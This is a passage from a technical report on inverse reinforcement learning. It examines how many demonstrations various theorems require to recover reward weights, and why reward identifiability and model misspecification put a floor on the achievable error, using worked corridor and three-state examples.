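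The first term is the error from limited data, which grows with γ̂ because both M and 1/(1 − γ̂) grow. The second is the error from planning with the wrong horizon, which falls to zero as γ̂ approaches γ₀. The best value of γ̂ may therefore lie between 0 and γ₀, and more data should move it towards γ₀.

The theorem supports this explanation less than it appears to. Xu and colleagues count just one possible policy at γ̂ = 0, which is correct only if all the candidate rewards agree on which action is best immediately. If they can disagree, any policy is optimal under some reward even with no foresight, so a short horizon does not rule out any policies. The proof is also inconsistent about the sample size, because the main text has a reward error that shrinks as 1/√N, but the detailed derivation in the appendix gives a threshold that grows as √N. Even as stated, the bound is very loose. With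 γ₀ = 0.99 and γ̂ = 0.9, the second term alone is 90R, although no policy can lose more than 100R.

The experiments are better evidence. Xu and colleagues used four kinds of grid task with 100 or 225 states, nine actions and a 10% chance of a random move. Two tasks had rewards at a few goal cells, and in the other two the rewards depended on nearby coloured objects. They tested a linear programming method with a true discount factor of 0.99 and a maximum entropy method with a true horizon of 20 steps. They counted the states in which the learner's action differed from the expert's and averaged the counts over ten random environments per task.

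In all four tasks, with both methods and every amount of data, the best assumed horizon was shorter than the true one. The best horizon was long with very few observations, dropped sharply with somewhat more, and then gradually rose again. Xu and colleagues suggest that a learner with hardly any data benefits most from extending what it has seen to neighbouring states, which takes a long horizon, and that overfitting becomes the main problem only with a moderate amount of data. The theorem explains the later rise but not the initial drop.

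Some of the shorter horizon's advantage may come from how the researchers adapted the two methods. In the linear programming method, they set the transitions out of unobserved states to zero, which cuts off any future that passes through such a state. A learner with a long horizon relies more on these truncated futures. For the maximum entropy method, they generated new demonstrations for each assumed horizon and kept the total number of states the same. With 100 states, a horizon of five steps gives 20 random starting points, while a horizon of 20 gives five. The shorter horizon therefore had more varied data as well as a simpler model.

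In practice, the learner can choose the horizon by cross-validation. Xu and colleagues fitted a reward to 80% of the observations for each of 20 candidate discount factors, and kept the factor that best predicted the remaining 20%. The resulting policies made almost as few errors as those using the best horizon, which was found by checking every state, and clearly fewer than those using the true discount factor.

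However, this procedure selects the discount factor that best predicts actions, which may not give accurate weights. If all the choices in the one-target corridor come from one step away, every discount factor above zero predicts the held-out choices equally well once the observer refits the weight. Cross-validation then cannot distinguish γ = 0.6 from γ = 0.9, although the first gives a weight of 0.30 and the second a weight of 1.

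## What do the general theorems guarantee?

The calculations so far used the details of one problem, such as the Q-values in a corridor and the reliability of the walker. Researchers have also proved sample sizes that hold for every environment of a given kind. For problems about the size of the sidewalk modules, these range from thousands of trajectories to billions of simulator queries or more. Most of the results guarantee something other than accurate weights, and in some, the samples include none of the demonstrator's choices.

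### Matching the expert's feature totals

In each round, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm looks for the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, then computes the best policy for those weights. Once the margin is small enough, some mixture of the policies collects nearly the same discounted feature totals as the expert. The number of expert trajectories that guarantees this is

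m ≥ [2k/(ε(1 − γ))²] × log(2k/δ)

where k is the number of features, ε the largest acceptable policy loss, and δ the acceptable risk of exceeding it. The features lie between 0 and 1 and the absolute weights sum to at most one, so no policy can earn more than 1/(1 − γ).

The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to each feature total. The inequality limits how far an average of bounded quantities is likely to be from its mean. If each of the k totals is off by at most ε/(2√k), the vector of totals is off by at most ε/2 in Euclidean distance, which leaves ε/2 for the algorithm's own error. Solving for m gives exactly the printed formula.

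With 10 features, γ = 0.9 and 95% confidence, keeping the loss below 1 takes about 12,000 trajectories, and keeping it below 0.1 takes 1.2 million. The maximum reward here is 10, so a loss of 1 is 10% of the maximum. The formula gives 12,000 for a 10% loss at any discount factor, because ε(1 − γ) stays at 0.1.

In Abbeel and Ng's grid experiment, with 64 features and γ = 0.99, the formula requires about 100,000 trajectories for the same relative loss, but they report that only a few were enough to approach the expert's performance. When they gave the algorithm the list of features with non-zero weights, it needed even fewer. In a driving simulator with 15 features, they used one two-minute trajectory of 1,200 samples for each of five driving styles, and the learned policies reproduced all five, judging by eye.

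The formula's estimate is so much larger partly because Hoeffding's inequality allows each feature total to vary over its whole range from one trajectory to the next. Real totals often vary much less. An error-free walker that always starts from the same position in the one-target corridor collects the same total every time, so a single trajectory is enough to match it, while the formula requires about 74,000 for a loss of 0.1.

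That single trajectory leaves the weight almost unknown, and a very large number of trajectories may do the same. In the driving experiment, for example, one driver stayed in the middle lane throughout and ignored other cars. The weights behind the learned policy were 0.81 for the middle lane, −0.28 for the left lane, −0.51 for the right lane and about −0.01 for the grass on either side. Read as preferences, these weights mean that the driver would rather leave the road than use the right lane, but the demonstration contains no evidence about that.

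Such numbers can arise in one version of the algorithm, which sets the weights in each round to the difference between the expert's feature totals and those of the closest mixture of policies so far. If that mixture spends a lot of time in the right lane, the right lane gets a large negative weight. The weights indicate a direction in which to correct the learner, and they depend on the learner's earlier policies.

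In 2007 Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, reduced the dependence on the number of features. Their requirement is

m ≥ [2/(ε′(1 − γ))²] × log(2k/δ)

so k appears only inside the logarithm. The saving comes from measuring the error in the feature totals by its largest entry. When the weights sum to one, the error in a policy's value can't exceed the largest error in any one total, so there is no need to divide the tolerance by √k.

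However, ε′ can be at most a third of ε, which multiplies the requirement by nine. For a loss of 10% of the maximum, the new formula gives about 10,800 trajectories for 10 features, hardly fewer than before, and 14,100 for 64 features, about a seventh of the earlier number. Syed and Schapire believe that the better analysis also applies to Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, so the improvement probably comes from the proof and not from the learner getting more out of each trajectory.

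"A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning" treats learning as a game in which the apprentice chooses a policy and an opponent chooses the least favourable weights. The method assumes that the user knows whether each feature is good or bad, which lets the apprentice do better than the expert. In the paper's driving simulator, one expert drove slowly, hit 2.23 cars per second and constantly left the road. The apprentice trained on that expert drove at medium speed with no collisions, and an apprentice trained without any expert had the same results. A guarantee of good performance can therefore hold even when the demonstrations contribute nothing, so it is not evidence that the learner has inferred what the demonstrator wanted.

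Both formulas assume known transition probabilities. If the learner has to estimate them from the expert's trajectories, the number of trajectories Syed and Schapire require grows as S³A/ε³, for S states and A actions. With 121 states, five actions and ε = 0.1, the leading term is about 1.1 billion trajectories, not counting the logarithm and an unspecified constant.

### Samples that contain no choices

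In *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Komanduru and Honorio (2019) instead give the learner the expert's complete policy and ask for a reward that makes this policy optimal. The learner needs data only to estimate the transition probabilities. In their experiments, they generated this data by choosing actions uniformly at random, so none of the samples shows a decision by the expert.

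Their theorem needs a separation condition. Some reward whose absolute values sum to one over all states must make the expert's action better than every alternative by at least β in every state. With a reward of 1 at the end of the one-target corridor and γ = 0.9, the smallest margin is 0.074 within ten steps of the target and 0.026 within 20 steps. The definition uses the most favourable reward, so β may be larger than these margins.

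Without separation, the learner may never succeed. Suppose every non-zero reward that makes the expert's policy optimal also makes some other policy equally good. If the estimated transitions are even slightly wrong, the learner may find no non-zero reward that makes the expert's policy optimal, or may find one that doesn't do so in the true environment. Komanduru and Honorio conclude that these problems would take infinitely many samples.

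For n states and k actions (k no longer counts features), the number of samples that guarantees success is

m ≥ [64/(αβ²)] × [((n − 1)γ + 1)/(1 − γ)²]² × log(4nk/δ)

where α is the lowest probability with which one step from the starting state reaches any given state. Komanduru and Honorio summarise this as order n² log(nk), which treats α as a constant. But the proof has a single action reach all n states, and those probabilities can't sum to more than one, so α is at most 1/n. Under that assumption the bound grows at least as n³ log(nk).

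One of their experiments had five states, five actions, γ = 0.1 and β = 0.0032. Even with the largest possible α, the full formula requires about 710 million samples for 95% confidence. The order n² log(nk)/β², without constants, is about 8 million, and they report nearly complete success with sample sizes of that order.

Komanduru and Honorio also study the minimum number of samples needed, in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They construct a family of environments with two actions. The expert's action leads to every state with equal probability, while the other action's transition probabilities differ slightly between environments. Each environment has its own reward, which makes the expert's action optimal there and in no other member of the family. A learner that finds a correct reward has therefore identified its environment.

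Fano's inequality implies that a learner can't reliably pick one of many candidates until its data carry enough information to tell them apart. Samples from any two of these environments look much alike, so each sample adds little information, and the number of samples must grow at least as fast as n log n.

The gap between the two bounds is much wider than the gap between n log n and n² log(nk), because the lower bound uses environments in which β shrinks as n grows, roughly as 1/n^1.5. For 121 states, the lower bound proves only that 60 samples are too few for a success rate above one half. For the same environments with γ = 0.9, the 2019 formula guarantees success with about 3 × 10¹⁹ samples. The theorems don't determine where the real requirement lies between those numbers.

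A second version of the lower bound keeps β separate and scales as log n/(n²β²). For seven states and β = 0.0032, it is about 370 samples. Komanduru and Honorio tested five IRL methods on problems of this kind. All five failed more than half the time when the number of samples was near or below the predicted limit, and they improved only well above it.

### The whole set of compatible rewards

Finding one reward that fits does not show how many others fit equally well. In *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023) therefore estimate the feasible reward set, which contains every reward that makes the expert's policy optimal. Each reward is a table with an entry between −1 and 1 for every state, action and time step.

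To compare the estimated set with the true one, they take each reward in either set, find the closest reward in the other, and record the largest entry by which the two differ. The error is the worst result over all the rewards. This is the Hausdorff distance. They prove that there are environments in which any method that keeps the error below ε with probability 1 − δ needs, on average, a number of simulator queries of order

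(H³SA/ε²) × (log(1/δ) + S)

where H is the number of steps in a run, S the number of states and A the number of actions. If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, H³ becomes H². The main theorem takes the expert's policy as known, so the data again go entirely towards the transitions.

The proof shows where most of these symbols come from. It uses a state in which every action but one leads with equal probability to a good or a bad state, where the run stays until it ends. The remaining action, which the expert never takes, is slightly more likely to lead to the good state. The expert's behaviour is optimal only if that action has a lower immediate reward, by enough to cancel this advantage. To get the set right, the learner must find that action.

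In a run of 20 steps, with rewards of 1 and −1 in the two final states, the good state is worth up to 38 more than the bad one. Raising the probability of reaching the good state by 0.26 percentage points then changes the immediate reward by 0.1. A percentage estimated from 36,000 tries has a standard error of about 0.26 points. Repeating this for five actions in each of 121 states takes about 22 million tries. The required number grows as H² because the effect of a small change in probability builds up over the rest of the run, and as 1/ε² for the same reason as in the square-root law.

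The extra S in the second bracket comes from a harder case, in which an action can lead to many states, each with a probability slightly above or below the average. The learner must then estimate a separate probability for each state.

Metelli and colleagues also analyse a simple method that queries every state, action and step equally often. They prove that the number of queries it needs grows at the same rate as the lower bound, up to logarithmic factors. But with 121 states, five actions, 20 steps, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.01 and transitions that don't change over time, the lower bound is about 1.25 million queries, while the method's guarantee requires about 280 billion.

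An appendix covers the case where the expert's policy is unknown and each query also returns one of the expert's actions. If the expert takes each of its actions at least 5% of the time, learning the policy adds about 58,000 queries to the 280 billion. The term for these extra queries doesn't contain 1/ε², because the learner only has to find out which actions the expert ever takes. The learner can ignore how often the expert takes them, because the expert is assumed to take only optimal actions.

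That assumption excludes the softmax walker. If at every position the walker sometimes steps away from the target, then by this definition both directions must be optimal everywhere, and the only compatible weight on the target is zero. The calculation doesn't use how often the walker steps in each direction, although those frequencies would reveal the weight.

Even a perfect estimate of the set of rewards that the behaviour allows does not identify the true reward, because the set always includes the reward that is zero everywhere. More data bring the estimated set closer to the true set but do not shrink the true set. A Hausdorff distance of zero between the two sets is therefore a weaker result than a weight error of zero, because the observer still does not know which of the allowed rewards is the true one.

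The theorem also doesn't carry over directly to the state-only rewards used in this report. Metelli and colleagues show that with such rewards, a tiny error in the transitions can change the set drastically. Their example amounts to an expert choosing between two actions, one with a slightly better than even chance of reaching a particular final state and one with an exactly even chance. The expert chooses the first. If the observer estimates its chance as slightly below one half, the expert appears to prefer the other final state. The distance between the true and estimated sets is then at least 1, however small the error in the probability. Requiring the reward to stay the same over time can cause a similar jump.

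### Batches of data and large state spaces

Later work tries to extend these guarantees to problems with too many states to list in a table. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) proves that no method can learn the feasible set efficiently when the state space is large or continuous, unless the problem has additional structure. The structure of a linear MDP, where both the rewards and the transition probabilities are linear in known features, is not enough. Intuitively, every state adds its own constraint on the reward, and the expert's action in one state need not reveal its action in another.

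Their solution is to score individual rewards. A reward's score is the difference between the best policy's expected return under that reward and the expert's, so the feasible set consists of the rewards that score zero. The learner can then classify rewards as compatible or incompatible without describing the whole set.

Classification is easier than recovering the set, but it determines a weight less precisely because it accepts rewards that fit only approximately. For example, if a walker in the two-target corridor starts right beside B and walks to A, the weights fit this walk perfectly when w_A is at least 0.653. If the observer also accepts rewards under which the walker loses up to 0.1, the lower limit falls to 0.588.

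In return, the number of samples required in linear MDPs does not depend on the number of states. To estimate the transitions well enough, a learner that can explore needs on the order of H³SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε² samples in a tabular MDP, and H⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε² in a linear MDP with d features. The combined sidewalk problem has more than 1.7 million states. Leaving out the common factor H³/ε² and the confidence terms, the tabular requirement is about 1.6 × 10¹³, while the linear requirement with 50 features and 20 steps is one million. A real sidewalk might not meet the linearity condition.

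The score compares the expert with the best alternative, but a fixed batch of data may contain nothing about where the alternatives lead. Lazzati and colleagues therefore define more cautious scores for this setting. For small tabular MDPs, the amount of data they require grows as 1/d_min, where d_min measures how often the batch covers its rarest state-action pair. With perfectly even coverage, d_min is 1/(SA) and the requirement is of order H⁴S²A/ε², apart from the confidence terms. This is only one factor of H more than with exploration. They leave batches in linear MDPs to future work.

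*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* also uses fixed data. It proves that the feasible set shrinks as demonstrators are added, and gives an algorithm that approximates the relevant functions in high-dimensional environments. The experiments cover a grid world and fine-tuning a large language model.

### Why the walking simulation needed so little

The main bounds differ in almost everything except that they all count samples.

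| Source | What each sample is | What the theorem guarantees | What it assumes | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng | An expert trajectory | Low policy loss | Known transitions, k known features | k log(k/δ)/(ε(1 − γ))² |
| Syed and Schapire | An expert trajectory | Low policy loss, possibly better than the expert | The same, plus the sign of each feature | log(k/δ)/(ε(1 − γ))² |
| Komanduru and Honorio, upper bound | An observed transition | A reward that makes the expert optimal | Known policy, separation β | n² log(nk)/(αβ²) |
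| Komanduru and Honorio, lower bound | An observed transition | Fewer samples fail at least half the time | Known policy, β shrinking with n | n log n |
| Metelli and colleagues | A simulator query | The whole set of compatible rewards | An expert who never errs | H³SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε² |
| Lazzati and colleagues | A transition from exploration | Correct scores for rewards | Linear rewards and transitions | H⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε² |

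Rothkopf and Ballard's observer already knew how the walker moved. In the example with 121 states, such an observer doesn't need the 280 billion queries, only the 58,000 for learning the expert's policy. Most of those are unnecessary too, because an observer who estimates a few shared weights doesn't need to see every state.

The theorems must also hold in the worst environment their assumptions allow, whereas the simulation tested one kind of crowded sidewalk. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's fast-rate theorem is the general result closest to the walking problem, but in the corridor it still required several times as many choices as the large-sample formula.

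The simulation's advantage depends on its assumptions being right. If the observer had the wrong model of how people walk, or left out a goal, 300 pairs would still produce three precise-looking weights. A full table of rewards would be much harder to estimate, but it would still cover a goal the observer hadn't thought of.

### One bad state can set the number

A worst-case bound doesn't reflect most of the differences between states. In the one-target corridor, a choice one step from the target gives about as much information as 31 choices made 21 steps away. The bound of Metelli and colleagues multiplies by S, the number of states. In their proof, the difficult choice could be in any state, so the learner has to check them all, and the matching method queries them all equally. For a given S, the bound is therefore the same whether the environment has one difficult state or a hundred.

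When the other theorems account for differences between states or state-action pairs, they use a minimum. The separation β is the margin in the least clear state, α is the probability of reaching the least accessible state, and d_min measures the coverage of the rarest state-action pair. If the rarest pair goes from 1% of a batch to 0.01%, Lazzati and colleagues' data requirement rises a hundredfold, even if that pair is irrelevant to the weight the observer wants.

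Fisher information adds up across states, so an uninformative state does not reduce the information from the others. An observer estimating only a few reward weights can therefore ignore a state that would make a worst-case guarantee require an enormous amount of data.

The factor H² means that longer runs need more data, because a small error in the transitions has more time to affect the total reward. This effect disappears when the transitions are known. In the corridor, distant choices are less informative even though the transitions are known, so H² does not support Rothkopf and Ballard's remark about distal rewards.

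Metelli and colleagues leave open how to derive a bound that adapts to the particular problem. One difficulty they mention is that the gaps between good and bad actions, which are used to measure how hard a problem is in ordinary reinforcement learning, depend on the unknown reward in IRL. The corridor calculations have the same limitation, since we have to assume a weight before we can work out which choices are informative.

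## When does more data stop helping?

The mean squared error of an estimated weight has roughly two parts:

mean squared error ≈ v/n + b²

The first part is random error, which falls with the number of observations n and gives the square-root law. The second part, b², is the same at every n, so the RMS error levels off at b. This floor appears when some wrong weights fit the demonstrator's behaviour exactly as well as the true ones, or when the observer's model of the demonstrator makes wrong weights fit better.

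### Rewards that cancel along every path

Suppose the walker in the one-target corridor also earns a progress bonus on each step, equal to its distance from the target before the step minus γ times its distance afterwards. If it starts five steps away, its discounted bonuses add up to 5 whether it walks straight to the target or turns back halfway and tries again, because the distance subtracted after one step cancels the distance added at the next. The bonus raises the value of both actions equally, so it doesn't affect the walker's choices. However many of its steps we record, we can't tell whether the weight on the bonus is 0 or 100.

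Researchers call this potential shaping. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state and add Φ(s) − γΦ(s′) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along any path, everything cancels except the Φ of the starting state. If Φ is the same everywhere, shaping adds a constant to every reward. (In the corridor, the constant would have to keep coming after the walker arrives, or the walker would have a reason to dawdle.)

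Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that shaping is the only ambiguity in a table of rewards for states and actions, if the demonstrator maximises its reward plus a bonus for randomness and the observer knows the size of that bonus. For one of the sidewalk modules, with 121 states and five actions, the table has 605 entries. The policy supplies four independent probabilities per state, or 484 in all, so 121 numbers, one Φ for each state, remain free even with an infinite record of demonstrations.

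Some rewards also stay unknown because of where the demonstrator goes. If it can never reach a state, the demonstrations contain no evidence about the reward there. Cao and colleagues point out that the reward of a starting state is similarly hidden if the demonstrator never returns to it, even if the state appears in every run, because the demonstrator collects that reward whatever it does next. For states that the demonstrator visits only rarely, more data will eventually help.

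### Two rewards with the same behaviour

A walker moves among three states, A, B and C. From A it can go to B or C, from C it must go to B, and from B it must return to A. One walker earns 1 for each visit to A, another earns 0.9 for each visit to B, and neither earns anything elsewhere.

With γ = 0.9, the two walkers behave identically, because every visit to B leads to A one step later, and a reward of 0.9 now is worth the same as a reward of 1 one step later. From A, going to B is better than going to C by 0.426 for both walkers, so with η = 10 each goes to B 98.6% of the time. A walker that starts in A gets an extra 1 under the first reward for that initial visit, regardless of what it does next.

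The difference matters once the environment changes. If the walkers can also choose to stay in B, the one that earns its reward in A leaves B 99% of the time, while the other stays more than 99.9% of the time. An observer who picked the wrong reward would have predicted the original behaviour perfectly, but would now expect a walker to stay in B when it almost always leaves, or to leave when it almost always stays.

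Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version of this for demonstrators with a suitable bonus for randomness. A learned reward is guaranteed to produce the right behaviour under every small change in the transitions, and under any safety limits, only if it matches the true reward up to a constant. Without further data, the learner has to choose among the compatible rewards. Lazzati and Metelli propose planning with the average of a bounded set of them, which is a compromise between picking one at random and preparing for the worst one, but doesn't identify the true reward.

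### Which further observations remove the ambiguity?

The option to stay in B also lets the observer tell the two rewards apart. Cao and colleagues derive a simple test for rewards that depend only on the state, in environments where each action's outcome is certain. Two states are linked if the demonstrator can choose between them from a single state, which may be one of the two. If the links connect all the states, one demonstrator's policy determines the reward up to a constant. In the original example, B and C are linked, but A is not linked to either. Adding the option to stay in B links A to B.

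The observer can also distinguish the two rewards by watching additional walkers with a different discount factor. At γ = 0.6, the walker that earns 1 in A goes from A to B 90% of the time, and the walker that earns 0.9 in B does so 97% of the time.

A known deadline is another possibility. Cao and colleagues use these same three states to show that a horizon of seven steps is enough, provided the observer knows the final payoff and sees how choices change as the end approaches. With a fixed number of steps, some routes include more visits to A relative to B than others, so a reward in A no longer has an exact equivalent in B.

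For general rewards, Cao and colleagues prove that two environments, or two discount factors, determine the reward up to a constant if they are different enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the condition in terms of shaping. If shaping the true reward with one Φ in the first environment and another Φ in the second can produce the same new reward, the two environments cannot identify the true one, because the new reward explains the behaviour in both equally well. (A new reward that differs from the true one only by a constant doesn't count.)

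*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) shows how to check this condition by calculation. Two experts with the same reward have two unknown value functions, which together contain 2S numbers for S states. The experts' policies give linear equations for these numbers, and the reward is determined up to a constant exactly when the equations have rank 2S − 1. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions, and the equations had the required rank of 35 every time. The condition also held in a 100-cell grid when the experts differed only in how often their moves took them to an unintended cell, or only in their discount factors.

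The calculation needs the transition probabilities, and if the observer has only estimates of them, noise can make the equations seem to determine the reward when they don't. Rolland and colleagues therefore require the equations to pass the test with a margin, which is about 2.5 times the error in the estimated transitions for four actions and a discount factor of 0.9. Cao and colleagues add that when the equations only just determine the reward, small errors in the estimated policies cause large errors in the reward. More data would still help in that case, but slowly.

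Some ambiguity remains no matter how many experts are observed. If part of the state changes regardless of what the agent does, as the weather does, a reward that depends only on that part never affects the agent's choices. Rolland and colleagues tested this in a grid with wind. Observing four experts under different wind patterns did not determine the reward, and observing more did not help. But the rewards that fitted all four experts gave optimal behaviour under new wind patterns, so someone who only wanted to predict behaviour in other winds would not need more experts.

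### Why a short list of weights usually escapes

Shaping can change the reward in every state separately, but an observer with three known features can change only three weights. The ambiguity therefore affects the weights only if some combination of the features is a shaping reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that one environment determines the reward exactly if no combination is a shaping reward and the demonstrator has a suitable bonus for randomness and no safety limits. With safety limits, no combination of features may have the same effect as the limits either. An observer who knows the transitions can check this before collecting any data by computing the rank of a matrix.

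Rolland and colleagues give an example in which limiting the reward to a short list of features makes it identifiable. A firm chooses how much to invest, and its productivity changes in a way it can't control. The 400 states combine 20 levels of capital with 20 of productivity. With two such firms, identifying an arbitrary reward up to a constant requires a rank of 799, but the actual rank is 552, so there are 247 independent ways to change the reward, besides adding a constant, without changing what either firm does. If the reward is instead a weighted sum of output, remaining capital and investment, the behavior of the same two firms determines all three weights exactly.

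A badly chosen list of features can bring the problem back, as with the weight on the progress bonus. Another example is Abbeel and Ng's grid, which has one feature for each of its 64 blocks. Every cell belongs to exactly one block, so adding the same number to all 64 weights adds a constant to the reward.

Weight recovery also fails in the three-state example if the features are visits to A and visits to B. The walker's behaviour depends only on w_A + w_B/0.9, so a decrease in one weight can offset an increase in the other. If the weights must sum to one and η is known, they are technically identifiable, but only because 1/0.9 differs slightly from 1. With η = 10 and equal weights, estimating w_B with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 41,000 choices at A.

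### Scale and inverse temperature

Choices determine only the product ηw, so more data improve the estimate of that product but don't separate η from w. In the one-target corridor with η = 10 and w = 1, about 245 choices next to the target are enough to estimate the product to within 10%. If the observer knows η from another source to within 30%, the error in w is about 32%. Collecting 100 times as many choices reduces the error in the product to 1%, but the error in w falls only to about 30%.

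This matters most when researchers compare people. A distracted person who cares a lot about obstacles may walk exactly like an attentive person who cares less. The ratio of two weights for the same person doesn't have this problem if η is the same for both goals, because η then cancels out.

Cao and colleagues and Rolland and colleagues both assume that the observer knows how random the demonstrator is. An observer who doesn't know this can determine the reward at best up to an additive constant and a scale factor.

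Fixing both η and the sum of the weights, as Rothkopf and Ballard do, can distort the estimated weights if the assumed η is wrong. In the three-state example with equal weights, suppose the true η is 10 and the observer assumes 10.5. With the same weights, the walker would go from A to B 98.9% of the time at η = 10 and 99.1% of the time at η = 10.5. That small difference moves the estimate of w_B from 0.5 to 0.05, even with unlimited data.

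An observer needs a reward of known size to measure absolute weights. Suppose the observer increases the target's reward by adding a payment worth 1, and the estimated product of η and the weight rises from 10 to 20. Then η must be 10 and the original weight must be 1. This assumes that the demonstrator values the payment as intended and is no more attentive than before.

### The wrong model of the demonstrator

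An incorrect model of behavior leaves an error that more data can't remove, even when the weights are identifiable. Suppose the corridor walker follows the softmax rule on 90% of its steps and moves at random on the other 10%. With η = 10 and w = 1, it steps onto the target from the adjacent position 83% of the time, instead of the 87% that the softmax rule alone would produce. An observer who assumes a pure softmax walker attributes the extra mistakes to a lower weight, and the estimate converges to 0.845. After 24,500 choices, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.83 to 0.86, which excludes the true weight of 1.

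The same lapses distort the estimated weight more when the walker is otherwise reliable. At η = 50, a pure softmax walker would almost never miss the target from the position next to it, so nearly all the mistakes there are lapses, and the estimated weight is 0.31. A wrong discount factor and the split likelihood in Rothkopf and Ballard's paper likewise cause errors that more data doesn't remove.

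Skalse and Abate (2024) analyse the general case in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. The learner settles on a reward that would produce the demonstrator's behaviour if the learner's assumed model were correct. They call a model robust if this learned reward is always within a chosen distance of the true one. They measure distance after removing any shaping from both rewards and rescaling them to the same length, so two rewards have a distance of zero exactly when they rank all policies in the same order. They identify which kinds of misspecification keep the distance below a given limit, and conclude that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors.

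Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that when actions are continuous, such as steering angles, a small error in the assumed model of the demonstrator can cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any data set and any assumed model, they construct a demonstrator whose KL divergence from the model is arbitrarily small in every state, yet the squared error in the inferred reward parameters is more than half the largest squared distance between any two candidates. They do this by changing the demonstrator's probabilities only at the exact actions in the record. A narrow spike at one steering angle hardly changes the overall behaviour, but it greatly changes the likelihood of a record containing that angle. Hong and colleagues consider such a demonstrator unlikely in practice, and the construction doesn't carry over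 directly to a walker with a few discrete steps.

Their good result bounds the expected squared error by

(2/c) × KL divergence between the demonstrator and the model

where the divergence is an average over the states that the demonstrator visits, at the true weights. The constant c is a lower limit on how sharply the log-likelihood curves. Because the bound applies to the squared error, halving the limit on the error itself takes a fourfold reduction in the divergence. The theorem covers only the error from the wrong model. It takes the true weights to be those that fit the recorded data best under the correct model, which assumes away sampling error.

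For the walker whose mind wanders at η = 10, the divergence is 0.0056 per choice. If the candidate weights lie between 0 and 1, the curvature is at least 0.409, and the bound allows an error of up to 0.166. The actual error is 0.155. (Hong and colleagues also require the demonstrator's own policy to have this curvature. This walker's doesn't everywhere, but with unlimited data the argument only needs it for the assumed model.)

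In the corridor, this curvature is the Fisher information in a choice. For the same divergence, the squared error can therefore be about 31 times as large for choices made 21 steps from the target as for choices made next to it. So when the demonstrations come from states that provide little information about a weight, the estimate converges slowly and errors in the model can distort it more.

The condition is strict as written because it must hold for every action in every state. A single choice between two actions can never provide curvature for two free weights at once, although averaging over many different states can. Hong and colleagues describe a simple navigation problem that violates the condition, but small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the reward in their simulations with natural biases or in a test with human demonstrations.

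Skalse and Abate object that this result assumes a unique best-fitting reward, and that the distance between reward parameters can be large even when two rewards rank policies identically. These objections are serious for a full table of rewards but matter less for a few identifiable weights on a fixed scale, where the distance between parameters is the error of interest. By Skalse and Abate's measure, the corridor estimates of 0.845 and 0.31 have no error, because rescaling the only target doesn't change the ranking of policies.

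Small model errors are tolerable when the data strongly constrain every weight, but dangerous when the data barely constrain even one of them. Chan and colleagues found with short-sighted drivers that a model can be useful without being exactly right.

### What weaker experts can and cannot add

Poiani and colleagues show that suboptimal experts can reduce only part of the ambiguity in the reward. They split every reward compatible with an optimal expert into a shaping part and a set of penalties for actions the expert never takes. A weaker expert limits the penalties on actions that it takes and the optimal expert doesn't, but it provides no information about the shaping part.

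In the three-state example, suppose an optimal walker always goes from A to B, while a weaker one always goes to C and loses at most 2 in total value. If visits to C earn nothing, this loss is 1.573 times (w_A + w_B/0.9), so the sum in parentheses is at most 1.27. The observer still can't tell how much of the sum comes from A and how much from B, and more weak experts in the same environment won't help.

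The limit on the weaker expert's losses also has to be correct. If it is too low, it can exclude the true reward, and the estimate's error then has a new minimum that more data cannot reduce.

### Finding the floor in a plot

When the true weights are known, as in a simulation, a floor is easy to see. Plot the RMS error against the number of choices with logarithmic scales on both axes. Random error gives a straight line that halves with every fourfold increase in data. A floor makes the line bend and flatten. These are the approximate errors for the corridor walker next to the target, with η = 10 and w = 1:

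| Choices | Pure softmax walker | 10% of steps random |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.209 |
| 400 | 0.078 | 0.170 |
| 1,600 | 0.039 | 0.158 |
| 6,400 | 0.020 | 0.156 |
| 25,600 | 0.010 | 0.155 |

In the last column, the fixed error is larger than the random error after only about 80 choices.

An observer can't plot the error in the recovered weights against the amount of data for real demonstrators, because their true weights are unknown. The standard error can't replace this measure because it keeps falling with more data even if the estimate is converging to the wrong value. The observer can instead simulate demonstrators with known weights and plausible faults, fit the usual model to their demonstrations, and see where the error in the recovered weights levels off.

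Real data can still give some clues about the cause. If different starting values or priors lead to different weights with the same likelihood, the data do not identify the weights. The remedy is to observe behavior under a different environment, discount factor or deadline, or to remove a feature. If the ratios between weights stabilize but their absolute sizes depend on the assumed η, the observer should report the ratios or add a reward of known value.

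A wrong model often gives different weight estimates in different situations. For the reliable walker with lapses (η = 50), choices next to the target give a weight of 0.31, and choices 14 steps away give 0.81. About a hundred choices at each distance would reveal this difference, and the observer could then add a lapse rate to the model. For the walker with η = 10, the estimates are 0.845 next to the target and 0.89 at 11 steps away. Detecting that difference would take roughly 20,000 choices at each distance, so agreement between situations is only weak evidence that the model is right.

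## Can choosing what to observe reduce the number of demonstrations?

Choosing what to observe helps when some observations contain much more information about the weights than others. With one unknown weight and a softmax demonstrator, the largest possible saving is a factor equal to the Fisher information in the best state divided by the average over the states the observer would otherwise see. In the two-target corridor, with true weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and equal time in all seven positions, this factor is 1.09 at η = 10, so choosing saves almost nothing, but it rises to 2.8 at η = 100. For the walker that chooses between opposing targets only 1% of the time, the factor is 63.

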